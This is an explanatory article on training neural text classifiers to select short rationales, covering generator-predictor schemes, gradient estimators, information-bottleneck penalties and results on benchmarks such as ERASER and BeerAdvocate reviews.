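# Short Rationales for Neural Classifiers: The Information Bottleneck and Generator-Critic Training

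## Rationales, generators and predictors

A rationale is a small part of an input, such as a few words of a review, that serves as evidence for a label or a classifier's decision. Neural text classifiers make predictions through long chains of arithmetic that don't show a reader which words mattered, but a person can check a short highlighted passage. In the usual design, one neural network, the generator, selects the words, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone.

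*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) prints the words that several systems selected from a short review on the website BeerAdvocate, whose label for appearance is negative. The reviewer calls the beer "really cloudy, lots of sediment", with a "washed out yellow color", adds that it "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", and ends with "no head, no lacing" (lacing is foam that clings to the glass). One system selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", and a reader would guess the label from those words alone. Another selected a full stop, the word "looks", and the word "no" twice. This selection tells a reader almost nothing about the beer, but a predictor that trains alongside the generator can learn to classify from such selections.

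### The two-network scheme

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the scheme that later work varies. (They call the predictor the "encoder".) The training data hold only texts and labels, and nobody marks which words are good evidence. For each text, training goes through these steps:

1. The generator reads the whole text and gives every word a probability of selection.
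2. A random draw from those probabilities yields a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per word.
3. The mask multiplies the text, so that each unselected word becomes a vector of zeros.
4. The predictor receives this masked text, and nothing else, and outputs a label or rating.
5. Both networks adjust their parameters to lower a shared cost.

For star ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the cost is

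cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (breaks)

The penalty on a mask is λ₁ times the number of words it selects plus λ₂ times the number of breaks, which are the places where the mask switches from 0 to 1 or back. The researcher sets both weights. In a text of seven words, the masks 0110010 and 0111000 each select three words, but the first has four breaks and the second has two. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in the beer experiments, so the penalty is 3 + 8 = 11 units of λ₁ for the scattered mask and 3 + 4 = 7 for the single phrase. The scattered mask has the lower total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 4λ₁.

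The generator came in two versions. One decides on each word independently, given the text; the other goes through the text in order and takes its earlier selections into account. The second did slightly better. It selected 14% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate, and 96.3%, 95.1% and 80.2% of these words, respectively, were in sentences that human annotators had assigned to the right aspect. A baseline that selected the words with the highest attention weights (the weights by which a network averages over its input) reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These are strong results for a system trained without highlighted sentences, but the measure is lenient, because even a comma counts as correct if it is in the right sentence.

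The scheme is still in use. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, keep the generator, the mask and the zeroed words, and change the length penalty. A fixed price per word makes the final length hard to control, so they penalise the squared distance from a target length, for example 10% of the tokens in a film review. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

### Training through a mask of zeros and ones

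Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The backpropagation algorithm computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and each parameter then moves in the direction that lowers the loss. A mask of zeros and ones prevents the generator from learning this way. Sampling a mask entry amounts to adding random noise to the generator's score for a word and passing the sum through a step function, which returns 1 above zero and 0 below. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution* that the derivative of such a choice is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A small change in the score almost never flips the entry, so the gradient that reaches the generator's parameters through the mask is zero.

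Averaging the cost over all possible masks would restore a smooth function, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. The average beer review has about 145 words, and therefore about 4 × 10⁴³ masks.

Lei and colleagues sampled instead, with a policy gradient method known as REINFORCE. It rests on an identity:

gradient of E[cost] = E[cost × gradient of log p(mask)]

Here E stands for the average over the generator's possible masks. Estimating the right-hand side requires only sampled masks and their costs, with no derivative through the mask itself. Consider one word whose probability of selection is one half, and suppose the cost is 0.2 when the word is in the rationale and 0.6 when it is not. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the word's score is +0.5 when the word is selected and −0.5 when it is not. A draw that selects the word therefore gives a gradient estimate of 0.2 ×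 0.5 = +0.1, and a draw that omits it gives 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The average, −0.1, is the exact gradient, and its negative sign means that a higher score would lower the cost. But half of the draws give the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 0.4 from the cost removes the noise in this example, since both draws then give −0.1. A baseline can't remove all the noise in a real review, where 145 decisions share one cost and the effect of any one word is obscured by the others. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of this estimator grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled.

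Their own remedy, which Maddison and colleagues found independently, replaces the step function with a smooth curve. For a single mask entry it reads

soft entry = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score + noise) / τ))

where τ is a "temperature". If score plus noise comes to 0.8, the soft entry is 0.54 at τ = 5, 0.69 at τ = 1 and 0.9997 at τ = 0.1. High temperatures give steady gradients but a blurred mask; low temperatures give a nearly binary mask and erratic gradients. Practitioners usually start high and cool down, and Dai and Goebel go from 5 to 0.1. The gradients are biased, because they belong to the blurred mask rather than the binary one, but their variance is low. *MIL-BERT* (2026) describes REINFORCE as the usual tool for these systems until the Gumbel-Softmax became popular.

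Blurring is a problem for rationales because a word with weight 0.3 still reaches the predictor. The "straight-through" version rounds the mask to zeros and ones when computing the prediction and uses the derivative of the soft mask when computing gradients, so the predictor never receives an unselected word, even during training. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) instead stretches a continuous distribution slightly beyond the interval from 0 to 1 and clips values outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. Exact zeros and exact ones then have nonzero probability, and the values in between have ordinary gradients. At nearly the same selection rates as Lei and colleagues, the method reached precision of 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8% on the beer reviews. The gain of almost ten points on palate suggests that some of the original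 scheme's errors came from noisy training rather than from the idea itself.

### How much a rationale tells about the label

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y whose classes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. (Natural logarithms give nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.) If half the reviews are positive and half negative, H(Y) = 1 bit. Now let the rationale R be either a favourable or an unfavourable phrase, each half the time, and let the label agree with the phrase in 90% of cases. The uncertainty that remains once R is known, written H(Y|R), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the reduction:

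I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

A generator that selected the first full stop from every review would leave the uncertainty about the label at 1 bit, so it would provide no information about it.

Nobody can compute H(Y|R) directly for real text, but the predictor's training loss approximates it. For class labels, that loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. In the example, a predictor that assigns 90% to the class the phrase suggests has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, exactly H(Y|R). An overconfident predictor that assigns 99% has 0.68 bits, and one that always assigns 50% to each class has 1 bit. No predictor can average less than H(Y|R), and a flexible one with enough data comes close to it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that, because the dataset fixes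 H(Y), the selection with the lowest achievable cross-entropy also has the highest mutual information. Training both networks to predict well is therefore a way to search for the words that carry the most information about the label.

### Three conditions, and a code that cheats

Yu and colleagues state the conditions that a good rationale must satisfy in terms of the full text X, the rationale R and its complement C, which is the part of the text that the mask leaves out.

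- **Sufficiency:** p(Y|R) = p(Y|X). The rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** H(Y|C) ≥ H(Y|R) + h, for some margin h. The complement leaves clearly more doubt about the label than the rationale does.
- **Compactness:** the mask selects at most s words and has at most c breaks.

Without a compactness requirement, the whole text would qualify as a rationale. One can impose compactness with a word limit or with an information bottleneck, which penalizes the selection for what it reveals about the input. Compactness can conflict with comprehensiveness. In the swamp-water review, "pretty gross" and "like swamp water" are each enough to determine the label, so a compact rationale needs only one of the phrases, while a comprehensive one needs both. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats sufficiency as part of the definition of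 a rationale and comprehensiveness as an extra that some uses require.

The objective that Lei and colleagues minimise covers only sufficiency and compactness, and Yu and colleagues use a toy example to show that a rationale can satisfy both without explaining anything. Suppose the full text always determines the label, and the generator is good enough to work the label out. It then selects the first word of the text for class 0 and the last word for class 1. The predictor can get every label right from which end of the text the word came from. H(Y|R) is therefore zero, and the one-word rationale carries the full 1 bit. It scores better on the objective than the genuine phrase that carried 0.53 bits.

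In this failure, which researchers call degeneration, the generator and predictor learn a code instead of selecting real evidence. An opening "the" is unrelated to the label across the dataset, and becomes related only because the generator selects it for one class and not the other. Liu and colleagues explain that the predictor learns from pairs of rationale and label produced by a particular generator g, so it learns P(Y|R, g), which can differ from P(Y|R). Selection can make two variables dependent even if they are independent in the data. The full stop in the example above carried zero bits only because the generator selected it from every review.

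Real systems produce selections that look like such codes. Liu and colleagues show a beer review with a positive appearance label, in which a human annotator had marked the description of a "murky, semi-opaque honey" colour. The two-network system classified the review correctly but selected only a full stop as its rationale. They say they picked a striking case. Yu and colleagues trained the Lei model on short reviews of appearance and found that it tended to select colour words. In one positive review it selected the phrase about a dark-brown colour and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Nearly every appearance review opens with a colour, so they suspect that the generator had assigned some colours to the positive class and others to the negative. Colour may carry some real information about how a drinker rates a beer, but the model's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for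 a classifier given the full text. This gap is consistent with a code that worked on the training reviews and failed on new ones.

The toy code is not comprehensive. If the rationale is only the first or last word, all the evidence stays in the complement, so H(Y|C) is close to zero. Another network can test for this by predicting the label from the complement. A network trained to expose a fault in the rationale is called a critic.

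### What the explanation is about

Work called rationale extraction, or something similar, has three different aims, and a selection that serves one may fail another. For example, a classifier trained on whole reviews might have learned to rely on a brewery's name.

One aim is to explain the label in the data by finding what in the text makes the review negative. "Swamp water" is a good answer here, regardless of what any classifier does. Liu and colleagues call this aim "data-centric" and place the two-network scheme under it. A second aim is to explain an existing classifier, and that explanation has to include the brewery's name, however odd it looks. Post-hoc methods do this by probing a finished model, for example by altering the input and recording how the output changes. The third aim is to build a new classifier that predicts from its own rationale, so that the explanation is part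 of the computation. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) calls such methods "joint", because the explaining component trains together with the classifier. Such a system might also select the brewery's name, but a reader would at least see that it had.

Judging any of these requires distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) do in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They describe a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to doubt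 it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human highlights, because these reflect what people find convincing, and people do not know what the model computed.

Researchers disagree about whether the two-network scheme is faithful by construction. Dai and Goebel say that it is, and DeYoung and colleagues likewise treat models with a hard mask as inherently faithful, because the predictor sees only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Both sides have a point. The mask does keep unselected words from the predictor, but the generator reads the whole text. Under the first-word/last-word code, the unselected words determine the prediction, and the highlighted word only signals it to the predictor. The guarantee therefore covers the predictor but not the system as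 a whole. There is also no agreed way to measure the faithfulness of the rest of the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

### Datasets and overlap measures

BeerAdvocate, one of two collections that recur in the experiments, contains about 1.5 million reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. Human annotators have marked which aspect each sentence covers in 994 of the reviews. The average correlation between aspect ratings is 63.5%, so a model could predict the score for smell from praise of the taste. Lei and colleagues therefore chose training subsets with weaker correlations.

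ERASER, the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, gathers seven tasks with human-marked rationales:

| Task | What the model must decide | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial article reports that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 |
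| Movie Reviews | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true, given evidence spread over several sentences | 303 |
| CoS-E | The right choice in a multiple-choice question of common sense | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 16 |

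The benchmark includes removal scores, which compare predictions with and without the rationale, and two measures of overlap with the human marks. For token F1, precision is the share of selected words that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the model selected, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Intersection-over-union F1 divides the number of words that a selected passage and a marked passage share by the number that either contains, counts a match when the result exceeds 0.5, and computes F1 from the matches.

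Suppose an annotator marks the seven words from "looks" to "water" in the swamp-water review. A model that selects "pretty gross" has perfect precision and a recall of 2/7, so its token F1 is 0.44. Its intersection-over-union is also 2/7, which is too low to count as a match, so the selection scores zero on that measure. Extending the selection to "pretty gross, actually, like" raises token F1 to 0.73 and intersection-over-union to 4/7, which is high enough to count as a full match.

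The gap between the measures can be wide. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the Lei model on Movie Reviews without human rationales, it classified sentiment well, with an F1 of 0.920. Its rationales scored 0.322 on token F1 and 0.012 on intersection-over-union F1, so they included a fair number of the words people had marked but almost never recovered a marked passage.

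## The view that compression is enough: the information bottleneck

Lei and colleagues' penalty on each selected word keeps a rationale short, but it doesn't depend on how much information the words carry. The information bottleneck replaces it with a single criterion that rewards the information a selection carries about the label and penalises the information it carries about the input. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) defines a good explanation as "maximally informative about the black-box decision while compressive about a given ...". *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) applies the same criterion to classifiers that predict from their own rationales. Neither method has a critic. Both assume that if a selection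 still determines the label after the penalty has removed everything dispensable, what is left must be the evidence.

### The trade-off

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 to summarise data, not to explain classifiers. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) states the problem for an input X, a label Y, and a summary Z of X, which may include some randomness. The goal is to find the summary with the smallest I(Z;X) among all those for which I(Z;Y) reaches a chosen threshold. This relaxes the older idea of a minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps all the information the data contain about Y and discards as much of the rest as possible. Minimality matters because the complete input is always sufficient.

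In practice researchers fold the threshold into one objective:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β × I(Z;X)

The weight β sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of information. Suppose a short phrase carries 0.53 bits about the label and 10 bits about the review, while a longer passage carries 0.60 bits about the label and 40 bits about the review. At β = 0.01 the phrase scores 0.43 and the passage 0.20, so the phrase wins. At β = 0.001 the scores are 0.52 and 0.56, and the passage wins. (Some papers put β on the label term instead, so that a large β means little compression.)

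Tishby and others later made a stronger claim, that ordinary neural networks compress their inputs as they train, even without a compression penalty. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review the experiments against this claim. The compression phase disappeared when researchers retrained the same network with a different activation function, and in many networks without randomness, I(X;Z) does not depend on the weights. The rationale methods don't need the claim, since they add the penalty explicitly and draw their masks at random.

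### Two bounds that make it trainable

Neither mutual information is computable for real text. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each with a bound that a network can optimise. Both bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, r:

KL(p‖r) = Σ p ln(p/r)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

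The bound on the label term also underlies the two-network scheme. I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the predictor's cross-entropy, so lowering the predictor's loss raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y).

The input term needs a new step. By definition,

I(Z;X) = E[ln p(z|x) − ln p(z)]

The generator supplies p(z|x), the probability of a summary given one particular text. The difficulty is p(z), the overall probability of that summary, which requires an average over every possible text. Alemi and colleagues substitute a fixed distribution r(z), known as the prior. Because KL(p(z)‖r(z)) can't be negative, the average of ln p(z) is at least the average of ln r(z), and so

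I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))]

The bound overshoots by exactly KL(p(z)‖r(z)), so it is tight when the prior matches the summaries that the generator produces on average. Putting the two together gives a loss to minimise:

loss = −ln q(y|z) + β × KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))

where q(y|z) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label.

Alemi and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a summary of 256 random numbers per image. At β = 0.001 the network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. The best results came when the summary held between 10 and 100 bits about the image. As β rose past about 0.01, the summary held less than log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart, and the error rate rose sharply.

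The trade-off behaves as the theory predicts, but a reader cannot use a list of 256 numbers as an explanation. Murphy and Bassett (2022) point out in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information* that the standard bottleneck may extract any function of the input, however opaque, and does not show which part of the input the information came from.

### Sentence masks and a sparse prior

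Paranjape and colleagues make the summary readable by requiring it to be a selection from the text. The mask works as in the two-network scheme, except that it selects whole sentences. The generator selects sentence j with probability θⱼ, independently of the others, and the summary z is the masked text. The prior is also a mask, and it selects each sentence with the same fixed probability π, such as 0.2, whatever the text contains.

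The appendix of their paper works out the KL divergence for one sentence under this scheme. With probability 1 − θ the generator passes on zeros, and with probability θ it passes on the sentence. Comparing each case with the prior gives

(1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − π)] + θ ln[θ/(π p(x))]

Separating out p(x), the probability of the passage that gets through, leaves two parts:

KL(mask entry‖prior) − θ ln p(x)

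Paranjape and colleagues treat the second part as a constant and drop it. If θ and ln p(x) are uncorrelated across the data, −θ ln p(x) averages to the mean of θ times the input entropy H(X). If the mean of θ also equals π, the result is πH(X), which doesn't depend on the generator's parameters and so has no effect on training.

Both conditions depend on the generator's behavior, which changes during training. The mean of θ equals π only once the penalty has succeeded; until then, the dropped term would act as a further penalty on length. The requirement that θ and ln p(x) be uncorrelated matters more. The number of nats needed to specify the passage is −ln p(x), which is small for a stock remark such as "overall a good film" and large for a sentence full of names and plot details. It is the only part of the formula through which a sentence's content affects the penalty. A generator that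 selected the least informative sufficient evidence would favor passages with a small −ln p(x), so its θ would correlate with ln p(x). Assuming no correlation therefore rules out the preference that the bottleneck was supposed to create.

The loss that remains is

loss = −ln q(y|m⊙x) + β × Σⱼ KL(θⱼ‖π)

where m⊙x is the masked text and KL(θ‖π) = θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − π)].

The penalty now limits the information that the mask carries about the text, which differs from the information in the selected sentences. Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge that a mask of all ones carries no information about the text, because it is the same for every text, yet lets the whole text through. They rule this case out by fixing π below 0.5.

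### What the penalty depends on

In a review of ten sentences with π = 0.2, selecting a sentence with certainty adds ln(1/0.2) = ln 5 = 1.61 nats to the information penalty, and omitting one with certainty adds ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats. The penalty is therefore 2 × 1.61 + 8 × 0.22 = 5.00 nats for a mask that selects two sentences and omits eight, and 6.39 nats for one that selects three. Each extra selected sentence adds ln 4 = 1.39 nats, whatever its length or content. For all-or-nothing masks, then, the information penalty is a length penalty of ln[(1 − π)/π] per sentence, and it is the same for two sentences that serve as a code for the label as for two sentences of real evidence.

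The difference from a plain length penalty lies in uncertain masks. Each of the following has an expected length of two sentences:

| Selection probabilities | Sparse-prior penalty in nats | Plain length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences at 0.2 | 0 | 2λ |
| Two at 0.6, eight at 0.1 | 1.06 | 2λ |
| Two at 1, eight at 0 | 5.00 | 2λ |

The sparse prior thus adds a penalty when the generator moves a probability away from 0.2, so the generator does this only where it improves the prediction. The penalty applies below 0.2 as well as above it. If every probability fell to 0.04, the penalty would be 1.11 nats, and raising the probabilities back to 0.2 would remove it. A plain length penalty, by contrast, always pushes the probabilities towards zero.

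Paranjape and colleagues fix β at 1. Although they do not discuss it, the loss as written then keeps the masks uncertain at its optimum. In a two-class task, a generator that gives every sentence probability π incurs no penalty, and a predictor that ignores the text and gives each class probability one half has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The best generator and predictor must have a total loss at least this low, so their penalty can't average more than 0.69 nats per text. That is less than the penalty for the half-decided mask in the table and far less than the 5.00 nats for a certain one. The generator therefore learns something closer to a ranking of sentences than a selection.

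At test time, Paranjape and colleagues take the share π of sentences with the highest probabilities instead of drawing a mask, so a ten-sentence review with π = 0.2 always gets a two-sentence rationale. This makes comparisons between methods fair because every method gets the same budget. It also means that the researcher, not compression, sets the length of the final rationale.

### Results on six datasets

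The experiments cover BeerAdvocate and five ERASER tasks. They omit e-SNLI and CoS-E because the inputs in those two are a sentence or two long. The generator and the predictor each start from BERT-base, a pretrained language model that reads at most 512 tokens. The mask blocks unselected sentences at every layer of the predictor. Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE unstable and trained with the Gumbel-Softmax instead.

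They compare the sparse prior with a predictor that reads the full text and with two length penalties, an ordinary one and one that stops once the selected share falls to π. The table shows the second penalty, which usually performed better. All scores are averages over five training runs. The task score is F1, except for BeerAdvocate, where it is squared error and lower is better. Overlap is intersection-over-union F1 with human highlights.

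| Dataset | Task: full text | Task: length penalty | Task: sparse prior | Overlap: full text | Overlap: length penalty | Overlap: sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 36.2 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 29.2 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 47.3 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
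| BeerAdvocate (appearance) | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 37.8 | 49.0 | 52.3 |

The sparse prior beats the length penalty in every row on both measures. Some margins are small. Paranjape and colleagues saw scores vary by up to half a point between graphics cards, and the gap on MultiRC's task score is 0.4. But twelve wins out of twelve are hard to attribute to chance. The advantage also held with a different architecture that selected words instead of sentences (93.5 against 92.0 on Movie Reviews), and with the stretched distribution of Bastings and colleagues.

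Against the full text the picture is less flattering. The rationale costs between 0.4 points on BoolQ and 7.0 on Movie Reviews. And on Movie Reviews and MultiRC, highlighting the entire text agrees with the human marks better than the sparse prior's selection does. This is possible because Paranjape and colleagues count a passage as a match when the overlap exceeds 0.1, where ERASER's usual threshold is 0.5. (Their overlap figures are therefore much higher than those that DeYoung and colleagues report, and the two are not comparable.)

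A predictor trained and tested on only the human highlights beat the full-text predictor on all five ERASER tasks, scoring 97.0 on Movie Reviews and 85.9 on BoolQ. Annotators chose those passages to support the known answer, an advantage no generator has. Still, the result suggests that short rationales lose accuracy because the evidence is hard to find, not because the predictor needs the rest of the text.

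The clearest success is control over length during training. Paranjape and colleagues sampled masks 100 times and measured the share of sentences selected:

| Dataset | Target π | Length penalty | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

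The length penalty with a target has no effect below π, so nothing makes the masks denser once they become too sparse. On BoolQ, its predictor trained on about 4% of the sentences but had to classify from 20% under the fixed test-time budget. Some of the sparse prior's lead may come from avoiding this mismatch between training and testing rather than from better compression.

Paranjape and colleagues used human highlights to choose π. They tried values from 0.05 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that gave the best overlap with the highlights on the development sets. BeerAdvocate has highlights only for its test set, so they tuned on that. They tuned the length penalties by the same criterion, which keeps the comparison fair, but the method uses more human supervision than its label "unsupervised" suggests. The overlap scores are also a poor test of whether compression alone finds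 what people would mark.

Paranjape and colleagues also tried letting the network learn π, which would avoid this tuning. Without the dropped entropy term, the masks selected 98% of the sentences in Movie Reviews and 96% in FEVER, because π can rise towards 1 along with the selection probabilities, making the penalty vanish. Restoring the term πH(X) lowered the selected shares to 45% and 14%, close to the tuned values of 40% and 20%. But H(X) is unknown for real text, so they replaced it with a hand-set constant, which they concede is "not unlike" the weight on an ordinary length penalty. Whether π is fixed or learned, the compression therefore depends on a value the researcher chooses, either π itself or the constant that multiplies it.

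Human annotation made a larger difference than the choice of penalty. In a further experiment, a quarter of the training texts had human highlights. On FEVER, task F1 rose from 84.7 to 88.8 and overlap from 45.5 to 66.6. On MultiRC, F1 rose from 62.1 to 66.4 and overlap from 24.3 to 54.4. Both F1 scores were within a point of the full-text predictor's. Movie Reviews gained only 1.4 points of F1, and on BoolQ F1 fell by 1.8 points even though overlap almost doubled. In this version the annotation loss replaces the information penalty, so the gains are evidence for the value of highlights but not evidence for or against compression.

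The highlighted sentences can also help a reader guess why the model made an error, which partly makes up for the lost accuracy. In one example, the model judged that an article naming forced labour as a purpose of human trafficking supported the claim that unforced labour is a reason for it. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that the model matched the words but missed the prefix "un-".

### Explaining a finished model

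The same mathematics can explain an existing classifier. The label Y is then the classifier's output, and the second network learns to reproduce it from the selected features.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed the simplest version, L2X. The user picks a number k, and the generator learns to choose the k features S that maximise I(X_S;Y). L2X has no compression term because k already limits how many features are chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible generator chooses, for each input, the features that minimise the expected value of −log P(Y|x_S). In coding terms, someone who has seen these features needs the shortest message, on average, to learn the classifier's output. Since P(Y|x_S) is unknown, the second network approximates it, which again gives a lower bound on the mutual information. To let gradients pass through the selection, L2X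 makes k soft Gumbel-Softmax draws and gives each feature the largest weight it received in any of them.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives two conditions under which this information-theoretic reading is correct. The classifier's output must equal the true probability p(Y|X), and the second network's output must equal p(Y|X_S). The first condition always holds if Y means the classifier's own output, but fails for most classifiers if Y means the real label. The second holds only to the extent that the second network has learned well. When the second condition fails, L2X still finds features from which that network can imitate the classifier, but they need not be the most informative ones.

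On film reviews from the website IMDB, Chen and colleagues had L2X choose ten words per review, then zeroed the rest and gave the result to the original classifier. Its prediction matched the one it made on the full review 90.8% of the time. For images of the digits 3 and 8, four patches out of 49 gave 95.8% agreement. The original classifier supplied the training targets, but its weights did not change, so it can't have learned a private code with the generator. This makes the test stronger than measuring the accuracy of the jointly trained network. The test is still no guarantee, because later researchers found that L2X could pass on a digit's class through its choice of a single pixel.

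Bang and colleagues add the missing compression term in their method, VIBI, which maximises I(t;y) − β I(x;t), where t is the input masked to exactly k "chunks", such as words, sentences or squares of pixels. With β = 0, it reduces to L2X. They argue that counting chunks isn't enough, and compare two hypothetical explanations of a favourable film review, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking". Both have two words, but the first is redundant. They say the information penalty would favour the second because it shares less information with the review.

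This argument has two weaknesses. First, a repeated word adds little information, so "great, great" would normally carry less information about the review, and the penalty should favour it. If anything favours "thought-provoking", it is the label term. Second, Bang and colleagues bound I(x;t) by I(x;z) plus the entropy of the input, H(X), where z is the mask, and then drop H(X) as a constant. No summary can carry more than H(X) about X, so the bound holds for every explanation without restricting any of them. The remaining penalty applies only to the mask, as in the sparse prior, and depends on which positions the generator favours, not on whether the words there repeat each other.

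The penalty seems to have a practical benefit, for a different reason. During training, both methods use soft masks, in which unselected chunks keep a small weight. Bang and colleagues measured how well the second network imitates the classifier with soft masks and then with hard ones, which set the unselected chunks to zero. On digits with six patches, the second network in L2X agreed with the classifier 95.7% of the time with soft masks and 51.1% with hard ones. For VIBI, the figures were 95.6% and 70.1%. Much of the agreement under soft masks apparently depended on the small weights of patches that a reader wouldn't see highlighted, although part of the drop may have occurred because the network hadn't been trained on hard masks. The results on film reviews are closer. With five words, VIBI led by 65.7% to 63.8%, and with three five-word phrases, L2X led by 69.4% to 66.0%. These figures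 are the best of three runs, and they come from the network that trained with the generator, so the two may have developed a code between them.

Bang and colleagues also used VIBI's explanations to help decide when to accept a model's positive predictions, which doesn't require people to judge the highlights. The model predicted which immune-cell receptors bind to which protein fragments. It found 79% of the true bindings in the database it had trained on but only 40% in another. When VIBI highlighted the same amino acids in a new receptor as in a known one that binds the same fragment, the model's score for the new pair predicted real binding significantly better.

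### Putting a price on content

If a penalty on the mask doesn't penalise information, one remedy is to penalise the information that passes through, as Schulz and colleagues did for image classifiers in 2020. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. At each location inside a trained network, it mixes the network's signal with random noise in an adjustable proportion, and the penalty measures how much of the signal survives. Locations where noise would ruin the prediction keep their signal and form the explanation.

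Li and colleagues tried both kinds of penalty on classifiers of point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Their first version penalised only the mask. It gave sensible scores for PointNet, which processes each point largely on its own, but highlighted nearly every point for PointNet++, which blends the features of neighbouring points. Their second version adds noise and penalises the noisy features themselves, and it recovered distinct parts of objects from both networks. Penalising the mask is a fair substitute for penalising information only when each feature holds information about its own part of the input alone.

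Murphy and Bassett take the idea furthest, for data in tables. Each column passes through its own noisy channel, and the training loss includes a penalty on the nats that each channel carries. The penalty's weight, β, rises during training from almost zero until no information gets through, so one run produces a series of increasingly restricted models. These show which columns matter and which distinctions within a column matter. In data on bicycle rentals, for example, the channel for the day of the week learned mainly to separate weekends from working days. But the method requires columns with a fixed meaning, and the fourth sentence of one review doesn't correspond to the fourth sentence of another. A person also can't read a sentence blurred by noise.

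Other papers apply the objective to different parts of a network. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies it to a layer of concepts from which the classifier must make its prediction. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) penalizes communication between image patches during training and records which attention heads become active first as the penalty decreases. Work on text rationales still uses explicit length targets. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) uses a regularizer with a preset target for the share of text selected, much as Dai and Goebel do.

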